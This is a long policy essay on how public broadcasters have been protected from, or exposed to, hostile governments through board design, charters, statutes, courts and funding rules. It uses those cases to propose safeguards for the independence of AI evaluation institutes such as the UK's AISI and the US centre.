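The averages assume that election dates are unrelated to the board's calendar. Staggering leaves the average wait unchanged, but it prevents a new government from taking over the board immediately and stops a departing one from filling every seat just before it loses power. With staggered six-year terms, however, any government that lasts four years is certain to get its majority. Staggered nine-year terms are better suited to Britain, where a parliament lasts at most five years. Nine-year terms that all start together are the most dangerous, as Hungary's media council showed.

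Dividing the power to appoint members protects a body's independence more than staggering their terms does. A government that fills only three of nine seats never gets a majority, however long it stays in office, unless it changes the law or has allies among those who fill the other seats.

Fixed, non-renewable terms remove a member's reason to please whoever would decide on reappointment. But they also force out good people and make every member think about their next job.

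For-cause removal means an office-holder can lose the post only for listed reasons, such as misconduct. How well this protects them depends on who decides whether such a reason exists. ZDF's director-general has better protection than most, because three-fifths of the members of both councils must agree to a dismissal.

### What American law still allows

American law used this protection for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains how it ended for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute let the president remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*,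 the 1935 decision that had allowed such protections.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses any of that power must answer to the president and be removable at will. The Court didn't fully define executive power, but it said that an agency uses it when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", for example by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court. Dozens of other commissions have similar protections against removal, which now look shaky.

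The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld its governors' protection from dismissal on the same day because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration hadn't let a governor argue her case. On either reading, an AI testing body founded in the 2020s could hardly claim a similar history.

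Congress still has several legal forms to choose from, none of them ideal.

| Legal form | Protection for its leaders | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Commission that can make or enforce rules | Senate approval of members; minimum attendance; votes that need more than a simple majority | The president can probably dismiss members at will |
| Advisory testing office inside a department | Possibly for-cause removal, since the Court left lower-ranking officers undecided | Years of legal uncertainty |
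| Testing body that works for Congress | Removal rules that the president doesn't control | No power to enforce the law |
| Private non-profit under a government contract | Its own board hires and dismisses | The government can end the contract |

The third row relies on Roberts's statement that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is already such an agency. Trump also tried to remove board members of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private body, so private status offers less protection than it seems to.

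The US centre has the best legal argument for the second form. It makes no rules and brings no lawsuits, and its director reports to the head of NIST. The opinion accepted that some offices don't involve executive power, but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts's examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, not ordinary agencies. The argument therefore may not protect the centre's director from dismissal.

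The ruling also makes it harder to give an American testing body both stronger powers and protected leaders. A body that can force companies to hand over models is acting against private parties, so its leaders probably can't be protected from dismissal by the president. Congress could give a regulator the power to demand models and a separate laboratory the job of testing them. The laboratory's leaders might then be protected, but they would depend on the regulator for access to the models.

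### A board for an AI evaluation body

British law has no equivalent obstacle, so Parliament could give AISI a nine-member board by statute. Ministers and a cross-party committee of MPs might choose three members between them, which would respect the German limit. Scientific academies could choose three more. Organisations that depend on honest results, such as hospitals and cyber-defence groups, could choose two, and AISI's own staff could elect the ninth, as the ABC's staff elect one of its directors. Nobody with a job, shares or a substantial contract at an AI company should sit on the board. The German court's test would help in applying this rule, because it is based on what a person stands to gain rather than who formally employs them.

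Germany's limit on politicians in its broadcasting councils is worth copying for AI evaluators, but its reason for making those councils broad doesn't apply to AI testing. A broadcaster should reflect the many views in society, so churches and unions have an obvious place in supervising it. An evaluator needs to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and a wider range of opinions on the board won't make that test more accurate.

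The board would appoint the director through a competition and write the selection criteria itself. Australian ministers set the criteria for their own panel, which lets them favour a candidate before anyone has applied. Interviews alone are a poor test of technical skill. Candidates for BBC chair took a filmed media test, and the board could similarly give each candidate for director a flawed AI evaluation and a few hours to find what is wrong with it. For example, the test questions might have been in the model's training data, or the testers might have given the model too few attempts. Evaluators from institutes in other countries could mark the answers without knowing the candidates' names.

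Candidates should declare past employers, investments and any contact with ministers or AI companies about the job. Ministers should make the same declaration, since the panel in Sharp's case had no way to learn what Johnson knew. The government decides who can see secret material, so it could veto a director by refusing security clearance. An independent judge should be able to review a refusal in private.

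A single five-year term seems about right for the director. It is long enough to outlast most ministers, and a technical leader's knowledge of AI may not stay current much beyond five years. Only the board should be able to dismiss the director, by six votes out of nine, for serious misconduct, incapacity, a hidden conflict of interest or a grave security breach. The board should publish its reasons as far as security allows. A minister could ask the board to look into a complaint but wouldn't get a vote.

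### Would these rules have saved the director removed in 2026?

Britain's rules would probably have protected Collin Burns from dismissal, because a past job at Anthropic isn't misconduct and the appointing board would have had to decide beforehand whether it disqualified him. Washington's rules probably wouldn't have protected him, even before the Supreme Court's ruling.

Protection against dismissal should start when the board announces its choice of leader. Burns may not have formally started the job, and protection that begins with the appointment wouldn't cover someone in that position.

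The White House also reportedly asked Burns to resign, and a removal rule doesn't cover resignations. A director with legal protection can refuse, but would then have to fight the president in the first week of a new job. Slaughter challenged her dismissal in court. A district court ordered her reinstatement and an appeals court declined to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it while it considered the case, and then ruled against her. Even if Burns had eventually won in court, somebody else would have been running the centre in the meantime.

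Rules on temporary leaders might have helped more. When Arvind Raman became the centre's acting director in July, he was also new to his main job as director of NIST, which had announced his confirmation only two weeks earlier (NIST, 2026). A statute could require the centre's deputy to take over when a director leaves and set a deadline of, say, four months for a permanent appointment. This wouldn't stop a president from removing a director, but it would make doing so less useful.

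### Party bargaining and slow decisions

The most common objection to appointment by councils is that political parties can control them, and the ZDF case supports it. Parties organised the council members into "circles of friends", and a group of politicians blocked an editor. Rules that require large majorities can make this worse, because each party can back another's candidate in exchange for a seat for its own. This fits Hanretty's finding that parliaments chose more partisan boards than ministers did.

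Limiting politicians to three seats out of nine makes such deals harder but doesn't rule them out. The other appointers have interests of their own. Some academy members' laboratories take money from AI companies, and the German court conceded that associations represent the public only imperfectly. It also warned that a fixed list of groups becomes outdated. Parliament could review the list of appointing bodies every six years or so, though each review would give a hostile government a chance to interfere.

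Delay is a more serious worry for AI than for television. A board that had to approve each test could never have kept up with AISI's work on Claude Mythos. The board shouldn't have to approve individual tests. It can hire the director, approve a testing policy once a year and handle complaints, while the director decides which models to test and what the results mean. ZDF divides the work in a similar way.

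The board could still delay choosing the director. If it can't agree within 90 days, the candidate whom the technical assessors ranked highest could take the job automatically. Board members would then have little to gain from holding out, and a minister couldn't keep the post empty by encouraging a deadlock. This would give the assessors more power, so the board should pick them before anyone knows who is applying.

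## What can a charter or statute protect, and who can rewrite it?

Rules about boards and directors last only as long as the document that contains them. A royal charter or a statute can stop a minister from changing a public body quickly and alone, but a government can still change the charter when it is renewed, and Parliament can repeal the statute. AISI has neither a charter nor a statute, so ministers can rename it or change its purpose by announcement. Britain's strongest protection would probably be an act of Parliament that creates a permanent institute and leaves the test methods to its staff.

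The table starts with the legal basis that is easiest to change.

| Legal basis | Who must agree to a change | Broadcaster | AI evaluation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative decision | A minister or department | ERT in Greece, in 2013 | AISI; the US centre; the EU AI Office as an organisation |
| Royal charter | Ministers, acting through the monarch | BBC | None |
| Ordinary statute | A majority in parliament | Channel 4 in Britain | South Korea's institute |
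| Supranational law | The European Parliament and most EU governments | Public broadcasters in the EU | The EU AI Office's powers |
| Constitution | In Germany, two-thirds of both houses | ZDF | None |

The EU AI Office appears twice because the European Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, while the power to demand access to a model comes from the AI Act. The Commission could reorganise the staff who use that power without changing the Act. South Korea's AI law allows the minister to run a safety institute but doesn't require it.

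### Ministers' decisions and ordinary laws

A statute gives a public body little protection if another law lets ministers bypass it. On 11 June 2013 the Greek government announced that it was closing ERT, the public broadcaster, and took it off the air that night. ERT had its own statute, but an emergency decree had just allowed ministers to abolish public companies by joint decision, without a prior vote in parliament. Within a week Greece's highest administrative court ordered that public broadcasting continue, and a later government reopened ERT in 2015.

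A statute can delay a government's plans for a public broadcaster, as it did with Channel 4, which is publicly owned but funded by advertising. In April 2022 British ministers said they would sell it, which required an act of Parliament. Two prime ministers resigned before the government introduced a bill, and a new culture secretary dropped the plan in January 2023. The need for legislation gave opponents nine months to argue against a sale, though it didn't make one impossible. A government with a firm majority can move faster, as Slovakia's did when it replaced the national broadcaster by ordinary law in 2024.

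### The BBC's charter and its expiry date

A royal charter is a document in which the monarch, on ministers' advice, creates an organisation and sets its rules. The BBC's current Charter, its ninth, runs from January 2017 to the end of 2027. One article grants the BBC independence in editorial and creative decisions, scheduling and the management of its affairs, but makes that independence subject to the rest of the Charter, the law and a second document, the Framework Agreement.

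The Framework Agreement sets out in more detail how the BBC must carry out the Charter. A civil servant told MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the BBC has to agree to it, "unlike the charter". The UK government (2016) lists updates to the Agreement in May 2022 and December 2025, so part of the BBC's legal basis can change long before the Charter is renewed.

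Parliament has a small role in writing a charter. The UK government's *Britain’s Story* (2025), the consultation paper that opened the current review, sets out the steps. Ministers consult the public, publish firm plans in a white paper and put a draft charter online. Parliament debates the draft, and the Privy Council, which formally advises the monarch, approves it. MPs never have to pass the charter as a bill, so a government without a majority could issue one that Parliament would have rejected. This is the main reason to treat a charter as weaker than a statute.

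A charter gives more protection during its term than at renewal. In general, the Crown can't rewrite one unless the organisation agrees or the charter allows it. In 2016, ministers gave the BBC's Charter an unusual eleven-year term to keep the next renewal away from a general election. For most of that term, a hostile government would have needed either the BBC's consent or an act of Parliament to change the Charter.

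The charter's protection weakens as its end date approaches, because ministers decide at the same time whether the BBC continues, on what terms and with how much money. If they do nothing, the BBC's legal basis lapses on 31 December 2027. Eastern Eye reported the BBC's warning that the public could lose the broadcaster through government "inaction or apathy". BBC managers know what happens if the talks fail, so ministers don't need to threaten anything.

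The July 2026 hearing shows how this can work even under a friendly minister. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the BBC's headquarters should move north and that the new Charter should shift commissioning power out of London. She also wanted BBC workers on the board and had raised concerns with the director-general about planned job cuts. In the previous two years, she had publicly criticised the BBC over issues including a Gaza documentary and its Glastonbury coverage.

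Much of this is the goal-setting that Hanretty considers legitimate, and Nandy told MPs that editorial decisions were not for ministers. But the criticism of particular programmes came from the person in charge of writing the BBC's next Charter. Nobody has shown that an editor softened a story because of the review, and it would be very hard to find out whether one did.

These reviews also take up much of the BBC's time. A mid-term review ran from May 2022 to January 2024, and the current review started in December 2025 and must finish by the end of 2027. Together they cover about a third of the Charter's eleven years. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, complained of a "sense of almost perpetual government review" (Screen Daily, 2026).

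### Would a permanent charter help?

In its consultation paper, the government guaranteed that the next Charter would protect the BBC's editorial independence. It listed the Charter's length and the board's independence among the matters for review, and expected the next Charter to last at least until the end of the 2030s. In March 2026, about a week after the consultation closed, Nandy proposed removing the Charter's expiry date.

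Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, asked Nandy in July what would be permanent about a permanent charter. Nandy answered that the BBC's existence would no longer be in question every ten years, but that future governments would still negotiate its remit, structure and funding. Hinds objected that the BBC wouldn't exist without funding. Nandy conceded that a future government could do "enormous vandalism" to the BBC and called that the nature of democracy. The Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* (2026) had already made a similar objection from the other side of politics.

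Hinds was right that a permanent charter is a smaller change than it sounds, but it would still matter when talks fail. At present a government can put pressure on the BBC just by delaying. With a permanent charter, the BBC would carry on under the old terms until ministers agreed new ones. How much that helps depends on whether the old funding would continue too. If it didn't, the BBC would still face the same deadline.

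The review also covers appointments. Nandy wants ministers to stop filling four of the five board seats they control but keep choosing the chair, so that someone answers to Parliament for the BBC. In October, the MPs' committee recommended a permanent charter with formal public engagement every ten years, according to Demos.

Ministers had promised a white paper in 2026, and in July an official still hoped to settle it by the end of the year. But *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (Hibbs, 2026) reported that Burnham told MPs on 30 November "we haven't made a decision" about the licence fee. Four days later, *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?* (Timson, 2026) described a split cabinet and a White House objection to charging streaming customers. The BBC doesn't yet know the terms on which it would become permanent, because its funding is unsettled.

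### The "public lock"

In *Our BBC*, written for Demos, Padania, Perry and Curtis (2026) proposed a more ambitious plan, a permanent charter with a "public lock" on any amendment that threatened the BBC's future. Demos says such an amendment would need more than a simple majority in all four UK legislatures, and a citizens' assembly would have to deliberate on it first. A standing panel of 100 to 120 members of the public would also help oversee the BBC.

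Britain has tried something similar with the royal charter on press regulation, which followed the phone-hacking scandal. Ministers can amend that charter only after a two-thirds vote in each house of Parliament, and a 2013 act holds them to that condition. Such a requirement is therefore legally possible, and it would stop a government from quietly rewriting a charter through the Privy Council.

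The public lock wouldn't stop Parliament, because in British law a simple majority can override any earlier act or charter. A 2011 act required two-thirds of MPs to vote for an early general election. In 2019 Boris Johnson repeatedly failed to reach two-thirds, so the government passed a short new act by simple majority and held the election anyway. The lock would similarly make attacking the BBC politically harder, because a government would have to override it publicly, but the override could take only a few days.

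Requiring all four legislatures to agree is probably too strict. Northern Ireland's assembly was not functioning for about five of the seven years to early 2024, when nobody could have made a change that the lock covered. A court or an independent panel should also decide which amendments threaten the BBC's future, because ministers could avoid the lock by calling a change minor.

### Protection from outside national politics

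The European Media Freedom Act gives public broadcasters protection that a national parliament can't repeal. Article 5 makes four demands of member states:

- They must appoint a broadcaster's top managers through open procedures, with criteria fixed in advance and terms long enough to make independence effective.
- They may dismiss a manager early only in exceptional cases, when that person no longer meets conditions that national law set beforehand. The manager must get reasons and prior notice, and can go to court.
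- They must fund broadcasters by transparent criteria fixed in advance, with money that is adequate, sustainable and predictable.
- They must have an independent body, or some other mechanism free from government influence, check all this and publish the results.

The dismissal rule is the most useful of these, because a judge can tell whether a manager received notice and reasons. "Adequate" funding is much harder to judge. Article 5 covers managers but not the supervisory boards that often choose them, so a government might obey it and still fill the board with allies. National law sets the criteria, so a determined government has some room to write them in its own favor.

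Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, and a dismissed manager can rely on the Act in a national court. In December 2025 the Commission opened a case against Hungary that included its rules on public service media. Such a case starts with a formal letter and can take years to reach a judgment, so a government that wants a friendly broadcaster before the next election may risk one.

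Germany's protection comes from a few words in its constitution, the Basic Law, that guarantee freedom of reporting by broadcast. The Federal Constitutional Court reasons that because citizens form their opinions partly from broadcasting, this freedom exists for the public's benefit and not only for the broadcaster's. Legislators must therefore do more than keep the state out. They must write rules that keep broadcasting varied and prevent any single group, including the state, from controlling it. A law that lets politicians dominate a broadcaster is therefore unconstitutional.

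The court used an early version of this argument in 1961 to stop Chancellor Konrad Adenauer from launching a national television channel through a company the federal government controlled. The German states founded ZDF instead. In 2014, the court limited how many politicians could sit on ZDF's councils, relying on the same few words, which don't mention councils. The protection is therefore flexible, but it depends on who the judges are. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular broadcaster will survive. In 1998, for example, two regional broadcasters merged into SWR.

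No constitution guarantees the free testing of AI models. A German evaluator might appeal to the freedom of research, which the Basic Law protects in the same article as broadcasting freedom, but it is doubtful how far that covers scientists inside a ministry. The EU's AI Act requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently, but this doesn't apply to research institutes such as AISI's European counterparts. AISI can't get either kind of protection, because Britain is outside the EU and has no constitution that ranks above an act of Parliament.

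### Which legal form would suit AISI?

Ministers could make AISI an executive agency, a statutory public body or a chartered body.

| Form | What it takes to create | Who can abolish it | Separate legal existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate, as now | An announcement | Ministers | No |
| Executive agency | An announcement and a published framework document | Ministers | No |
| Statutory public body | An act of Parliament | Parliament | Yes |
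| Chartered body | A charter, on ministers' advice | Parliament; ministers if the charter expires or allows it | Yes |

Making AISI an executive agency, with its own chief executive and published accounts, would make its money and management easier to follow, but would not make it much safer. Public Health England was an executive agency with thousands of scientific staff. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the health secretary announced its abolition, which did not require an act of Parliament.

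A chartered body would be a legal person separate from the government, able to employ its own staff and sign its own contracts. Ministers could grant a charter without waiting for parliamentary time. But Britain's seven research councils all had royal charters, and an ordinary act of Parliament merged them into a single new organisation in 2018. A charter also can't force an AI company to hand over a model.

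A statute can protect both how a body does its work and when it can do it. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes the UK's official economic forecasts, is a good British model. Its 2011 act gives it "complete discretion" in how it does its work, but left one serious gap by letting the Chancellor decide when to ask for a forecast. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without one, although the OBR had offered to prepare it and nobody had interfered with its methods. Parliament closed the gap in 2024 with a law that lets the OBR assess major tax and spending plans even if the Treasury doesn't ask.

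AISI would need the same right to start its own work, or a minister could avoid an awkward finding by never requesting the test. A statute therefore seems the best choice. If a bill has to wait, a charter with no expiry date would be a reasonable stopgap.

### What the document should contain

These clauses could go into an act or, with less force, into a charter.

| Subject | Clause in plain words |
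|---|---|
| Purpose | The institute tests advanced AI systems for abilities and weaknesses that could cause serious harm, and informs the public and the government of what it finds. |
| Technical autonomy | The institute decides which systems to test, how to test them and what the results mean. Ministers may request a test but may not stop, delay or alter one. |
| Access | The institute may ask any developer for a system and must publish refusals. No minister may ask a developer to withhold a system from it. |
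| Publication | The institute publishes its findings without ministers' approval. It may leave out details that would help an attacker, and it must show where it has done so. |
| Amendment | Ministers must publish any proposed change and their reasons six months before Parliament votes. The institute may publish a reply. |
| Review | An independent panel reviews the institute every five years. The institute and its funding continue on the existing terms unless Parliament votes to change them. |

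The purpose clause would have required six months' notice and a vote before ministers could drop bias and disinformation from AISI's work, as they did in February 2025. The access clause as written lets a company refuse access, because a power to compel it would require an act of Parliament with penalties and a right of appeal.

Any government will reasonably want an exception for emergencies, since a test might itself be dangerous or reveal a military secret. The exception should be a written direction from a minister that a committee of MPs sees within days and that lapses after 30 days unless the committee renews it. A vague exception for "national security" would be much worse, because it could cover almost everything AISI does.

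The amendment clause deliberately leaves out a two-thirds rule. In an act, such a rule would look stronger than it is, because a new act passed by a simple majority could override it, as happened when the 2019 election was called. A new act could also cancel the six months' notice, but a government has less reason to cancel a delay than a rule that would block its amendment.

### Permanence in a field that changes every year

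The best argument against a permanent body is that nobody knows what AI testing will involve in ten years. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in five years, for example from one hour of a person's work to about two working years. Any test or threshold written into an act in 2027 would then be useless long before the first review.

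An act can give the institute a permanent purpose while letting its methods change. The broad dangers named in AISI's founding paper still describe the field well three years later, and the act should name dangers only at that level of generality. Staffing, security and relations with departments could go into an agreement between the institute and the government, like the BBC's. The tests belong in a document that the institute alone writes and revises at least once a year.

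The BBC Charter's promise of independence is subject to the Framework Agreement, so a document that is easier to change can limit the Charter. To avoid this, AISI's act should void any term of an agreement that reduces the institute's autonomy or its right to publish. Otherwise a government could remove those protections in an annex to an agreement, without amending the act.

A permanent institute might also be reluctant to drop its own tests, particularly if its reputation rests on them. An expiry date would push the institute to improve, but it would also give ministers leverage over its findings. It would be safer to require the institute to publish each year which tests it has dropped and why, and to include evaluators from other countries on the review panel, who would notice if the list was suspiciously short.

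## Which funding arrangements survive a hostile government?

No funding arrangement survives a government that has a majority, wants to make cuts and is willing to make them openly. The better arrangements force the government to cut slowly and publicly, and keep existing funding in place while the cuts are debated. Germany has the strongest protection, because an independent commission works out how much money public broadcasters need and a court can make the states pay it. AISI and the US centre have nothing similar. The best option for AISI is probably a four-year budget, checked by outsiders, that takes effect unless Parliament votes it down.

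### How quickly and visibly each can be cut

| Arrangement | Example | How a government can cut it | Speed | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | BBC | Freeze the fee, or make the broadcaster pay for something new | Days, if the broadcaster gives in | Low, because no household sees a cut |
| Earmarked tax | Yle, Finland | Change the tax law or freeze its inflation rises | Months | Medium |
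| Annual appropriation | CBC/Radio-Canada | Put a smaller sum in the next budget | Up to a year | Medium, as one line in a large budget |
| Multi-year settlement | Corporation for Public Broadcasting, US | Reopen or cancel it | Days to weeks | High if it takes a vote, low if it doesn't |
| Endowment | No large public broadcaster | Pass a law to tax or seize it | Months | High |

A hostile government can cut a licence fee even though the money comes from households and not from the Treasury, because ministers usually set the amount. If prices rise by 3% a year, freezing the fee for six years cuts its real value by 16%. Governments can also abolish the fee. Emmanuel Macron promised to scrap France's in March 2022, and parliament had done so by August.

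Finland replaced its licence fee with a special tax in 2013. The revenue goes into a fund outside the ordinary state budget, so a finance minister can't quietly divert it to other uses. Minna Horowitz and Hannu Nieminen, in the collection edited by Born and Lewis, consider this a real guarantee but warn that governments can still apply financial pressure indirectly. In 2024, for example, Finnish politicians agreed to freeze the broadcaster's annual inflation increase until 2027.

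Canada's parliament votes money for CBC/Radio-Canada every year. Stephen Harper's government cut about 10% of it in 2012, and Justin Trudeau's government more than reversed the cut four years later. In the 2025 election the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, promised to end funding for the English-language service. He lost, but a broadcaster that might lose most of its money at the next election has reason to be careful about offending politicians.

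A funding cut threatens independence when staff can connect it to something they published. A cut isn't interference in itself, since a government may be spending less on everything, but short funding periods make it easier for staff to draw that connection. *Better protecting BBC financial independence* (Moore, 2016) reports that the British government gave the BBC three one-year settlements in a row in the late 1970s, and that the Treasury even considered paying it in monthly or weekly instalments.

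### Nine days in October 2010

The BBC had a six-year funding settlement that began in 2007. Ministers reopened it without warning on 11 October 2010 and announced a new one on 20 October, after negotiating in private with a few senior BBC managers during the last days of a government-wide spending review.

Ministers first proposed that the BBC pay for the free television licences that the state provided to people over 75. The BBC avoided that but agreed to take on other costs, including the World Service, most of the funding for the Welsh-language channel S4C, local television and broadband rollout. Ministers also froze the licence fee at £145.50 until 2017. A committee of MPs complained that licence fee payers had no say and recommended that no government use this method again.

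The BBC's director-general, Mark Thompson, argued that the deal would at least keep any part of the BBC from being drawn into another spending review, because the government no longer paid for the World Service directly.

He was wrong, because in July 2015 ministers raised the free licences again, and the BBC agreed to take on their full cost by 2020, an estimated £650 million a year. In return, the licence fee would rise with inflation. The chair of the BBC Trust, then its governing body, called the decision legitimate but said the Trust could not "endorse the process". There is no official account of these talks, so Moore, whose study the Trust commissioned, relied on newspapers and a House of Lords debate. These sources described the talks as being just as rushed and secret as the first round.

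George Osborne, the Chancellor, said that a publicly funded body should make savings like any other. That is a fair argument for a smaller BBC budget, but it doesn't justify making a broadcaster pay for a welfare benefit or holding the talks in secret. The arrangement also shifted blame to the BBC. When it restricted free licences to poorer pensioners in 2020, many people were angry with the BBC instead of the government that had stopped paying.

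There is no good evidence that ministers meant either deal as punishment for particular programmes, but the cuts were large. According to Born and Lewis, a listeners' group calculated that public funding for the BBC's British services fell by 38% in real terms between 2010 and 2024.

The 2007 settlement failed because nothing stopped ministers from reopening it early, and no rule limited what the fee could pay for. Moore suggests fixing both and points out that Britain already funds other bodies more carefully. The rail regulator examined the plans of Network Rail, which runs the tracks, and set its spending at £38 billion for 2014 to 2019, £1.7 billion less than Network Rail had asked for. The Office for Budget Responsibility gets a four-year budget, but that promise is in a letter from the Treasury's top official, so it is weaker than the law that protects the office's forecasts.

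### How Congress took back two years of funding

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) was a private non-profit that Congress created in 1967 to pass federal money to public radio and television stations. From the 1970s, Congress approved its funding two years in advance so that no president or Congress could react to a programme by cutting next year's budget. Congress also specified in law that CPB was not a government agency, and barred federal officials from controlling it.

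These protections failed within a few months of 2025:

- **28 April:** The White House told three of CPB's five directors that President Trump had removed them. CPB sued the next day, arguing that he had no power to do so.
- **1 May:** Trump ordered CPB to stop funding NPR and PBS, the national radio and television networks, which he accused of bias.
- **3 June:** The White House asked Congress to cancel the $1.07 billion it had already approved for CPB for the next two years.
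- **8 June:** A judge refused CPB an emergency order, but the three directors stayed on the board. In July the Justice Department sued to force them out.
- **17 and 18 July:** The Senate approved the cancellation by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213. Trump signed it on 24 July.
- **1 August:** CPB announced that it would close. Most of its staff left at the end of September.
- **5 January 2026:** The remaining board voted to dissolve the corporation.

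Advance funding protected the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) from a president acting alone and from a Congress that failed to pass a budget, but it did little against a hostile majority in Congress. Most American laws need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block a bill. However, a 1974 law lets a president ask Congress to cancel money it has already approved, and the Senate can agree by a simple majority. A single vote removed two years of CPB's funding, and the process took 51 days from request to signature.

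The president stated his reasons for the cut, newspapers covered it for months, and every member's vote is on record. Publicity didn't prevent the cut, because many of the majority's own voters wanted it.

CPB may also have tried to save its funding by giving way, though it lost the funding anyway. In April 2025 it backed out of extending a contract under which NPR distributed programmes to stations by satellite. NPR sued, saying that CPB was trying to please the White House. CPB denied it, and the two settled that November. If NPR was right, CPB was acting in anticipation of what the White House wanted, which Hanretty's definition of independence rules out.

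The three directors were not forced out before CPB lost its funding, so its private status gave them some protection. That protection was of little use once CPB had no money to distribute. NPR and PBS made cuts but kept operating because most of their income came from elsewhere. Small rural stations were in greater danger because they depended far more on CPB.

### Germany's three steps

Almost every German household pays a monthly broadcasting fee, currently €18.36. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 20 July 2021* (2021) sets out how the 16 states decide the amount:

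1. The broadcasters plan their programmes and declare how much money they need.
2. A commission of experts, known by its German initials as KEF, checks those figures. The states appoint its members but can't give them instructions. KEF asks whether the plans fall within the broadcasters' legal remit and whether the costs are reasonable. It may not ask whether a programme is worth making. The broadcasters can comment on its draft.
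3. The states set the fee, starting from KEF's figure. They may depart from it only for reasons that others can check, such as an unreasonable burden on households.

The states may not use the fee to influence programmes or push through reforms. If they want a smaller broadcaster, they have to change its remit openly, through an ordinary law. The judges argue persuasively that improper influence over a budget usually leaves no trace in the procedure or the result, and is almost impossible to correct afterwards. Courts would rarely find proof of bad motives, so the process itself has to make abuse difficult.

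KEF does not approve everything broadcasters request. For 2021 to 2024, they declared needs that would have raised the monthly fee of €17.50 by €1.74. KEF allowed an increase of 86 cents, about half that amount.

### One state says no

Raising the fee requires approval from all 16 German state parliaments. In 2020, 15 approved KEF's figure, but Saxony-Anhalt's did not.

Saxony-Anhalt's premier had complained to the broadcasters that they neglected eastern Germany and asked them to base a joint institution in his state. On 8 December he withdrew the bill to increase the broadcasting fee because his coalition parties couldn't agree on it. Staatskanzlei Sachsen-Anhalt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zur Rundfunkbeitragsanpassung* (2021), a statement by the premier's office, says that withdrawing the bill guaranteed a working government during the pandemic. That may well have been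 true, but it was unrelated to how much money the broadcasters needed.

The broadcasters went to the Constitutional Court. The judges refused an urgent order because, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, the broadcasters could receive compensation later if they won. The increase therefore didn't take effect in January 2021 as planned.

In July the court ruled for the broadcasters, holding that they have a constitutional right to adequate funding and that every state shares the duty to provide it. A state that thinks KEF's figure is too high can't refuse to pay on its own. It has to persuade the other fifteen to adopt a different figure and give sound reasons for the change. The court rejected Saxony-Anhalt's argument for structural reform because the states may not pursue reform through the fee. It also rejected the state's appeal to the pandemic because the state hadn't explained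 how the pandemic changed the calculation.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court then put the fee increase into effect from 20 July 2021. It didn't backdate the increase to January, but *Successful constitutional complaints regarding the First Amended State Media Treaty* (2021) says that the next fee decision had to take the lost money into account. No British or American court could have put a funding increase into effect for a broadcaster.

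### The dispute since 2024

Even after the ruling, several states refused KEF's recommendation of €18.94 from January 2025. They cited the broadcasters' large reserves and ongoing reforms, according to Schmitz-Berndt (2026), in *KEF recommends significantly lower licence fee increase*. The argument about reform closely resembles one the court rejected in 2021. The main broadcasters, ARD and ZDF, filed new complaints in November 2024.

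In February 2026, KEF (2026) lowered its recommended fee to €18.64, starting in January 2027, mainly because more households were paying and interest rates had stayed high. Its estimate of what the broadcasters would spend had risen by 0.9%, so the lower fee does not prove the states right.

The refusal itself also helped lower the figure. The broadcasters seem to have postponed investments because the increase never came, which left them with more cash at the end of 2024. KEF's method counts this cash against future needs, even though the broadcasters will need it for the postponed investments. A government can therefore make a body appear to need less by withholding money. In a separate statement, KEF (2026) said that nobody had given verifiable reasons for departing from its figures.

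At a hearing in June 2026, the court's president, Stephan Harbarth, said the judges had difficult questions to settle about when states may depart from a recommendation (Knauth 2026, *Bundesverfassungsgericht verhandelt zum Rundfunkbeitrag*). They also have to consider whether KEF was entitled to lower its own figure (Jäckel 2026, *Eine kleine Geschichte der Rundfunkjustiz*). After two postponements, a ruling is now likely in the first quarter of 2027 (SatelliFax 2026, *Bericht*). Until then, households will probably go on paying €18.36 (Knauth 2026, *Urteil zum Rundfunkbeitrag wohl erst 2027*).

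KEF estimates that 20 cents on the monthly fee brings in about €400 million over four years. On that basis, two years without the 58-cent increase have cost the broadcasters roughly €600 million, less than 3% of their spending over the period. They kept receiving the old fee throughout, whereas CPB lost all its funding in less time than the German court took to schedule a hearing.

The third step is the weak point because the states save money while they do nothing. They have drafted a treaty under which KEF's figure would take effect automatically unless a certain number of states objected, but individual states have blocked it too.

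### One eighth or one sixth

Besides its regular money from Congress, the US centre has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computing. Journalists have put the centre's funding at one eighth of AISI's without the loan, or one sixth with it. Both figures are right if AISI has about $85 million a year.

| What counts as the centre's money | Amount | Share of $85 million |
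|---|---|---|
| Regular appropriation only, as ABC News counts it | $10 million | 12%, or about one eighth |
| Appropriation plus half of the loan, as Transformer counts it | $15 million | 18%, or about one sixth |

The lower figure is the better guide to what the centre can plan on. If it had to repay the whole loan from its own budget over five years, it would have only $8 million a year to spend. The White House also has more influence over the loan than over the appropriation, because an official from the president's budget office chairs the board that runs the fund.

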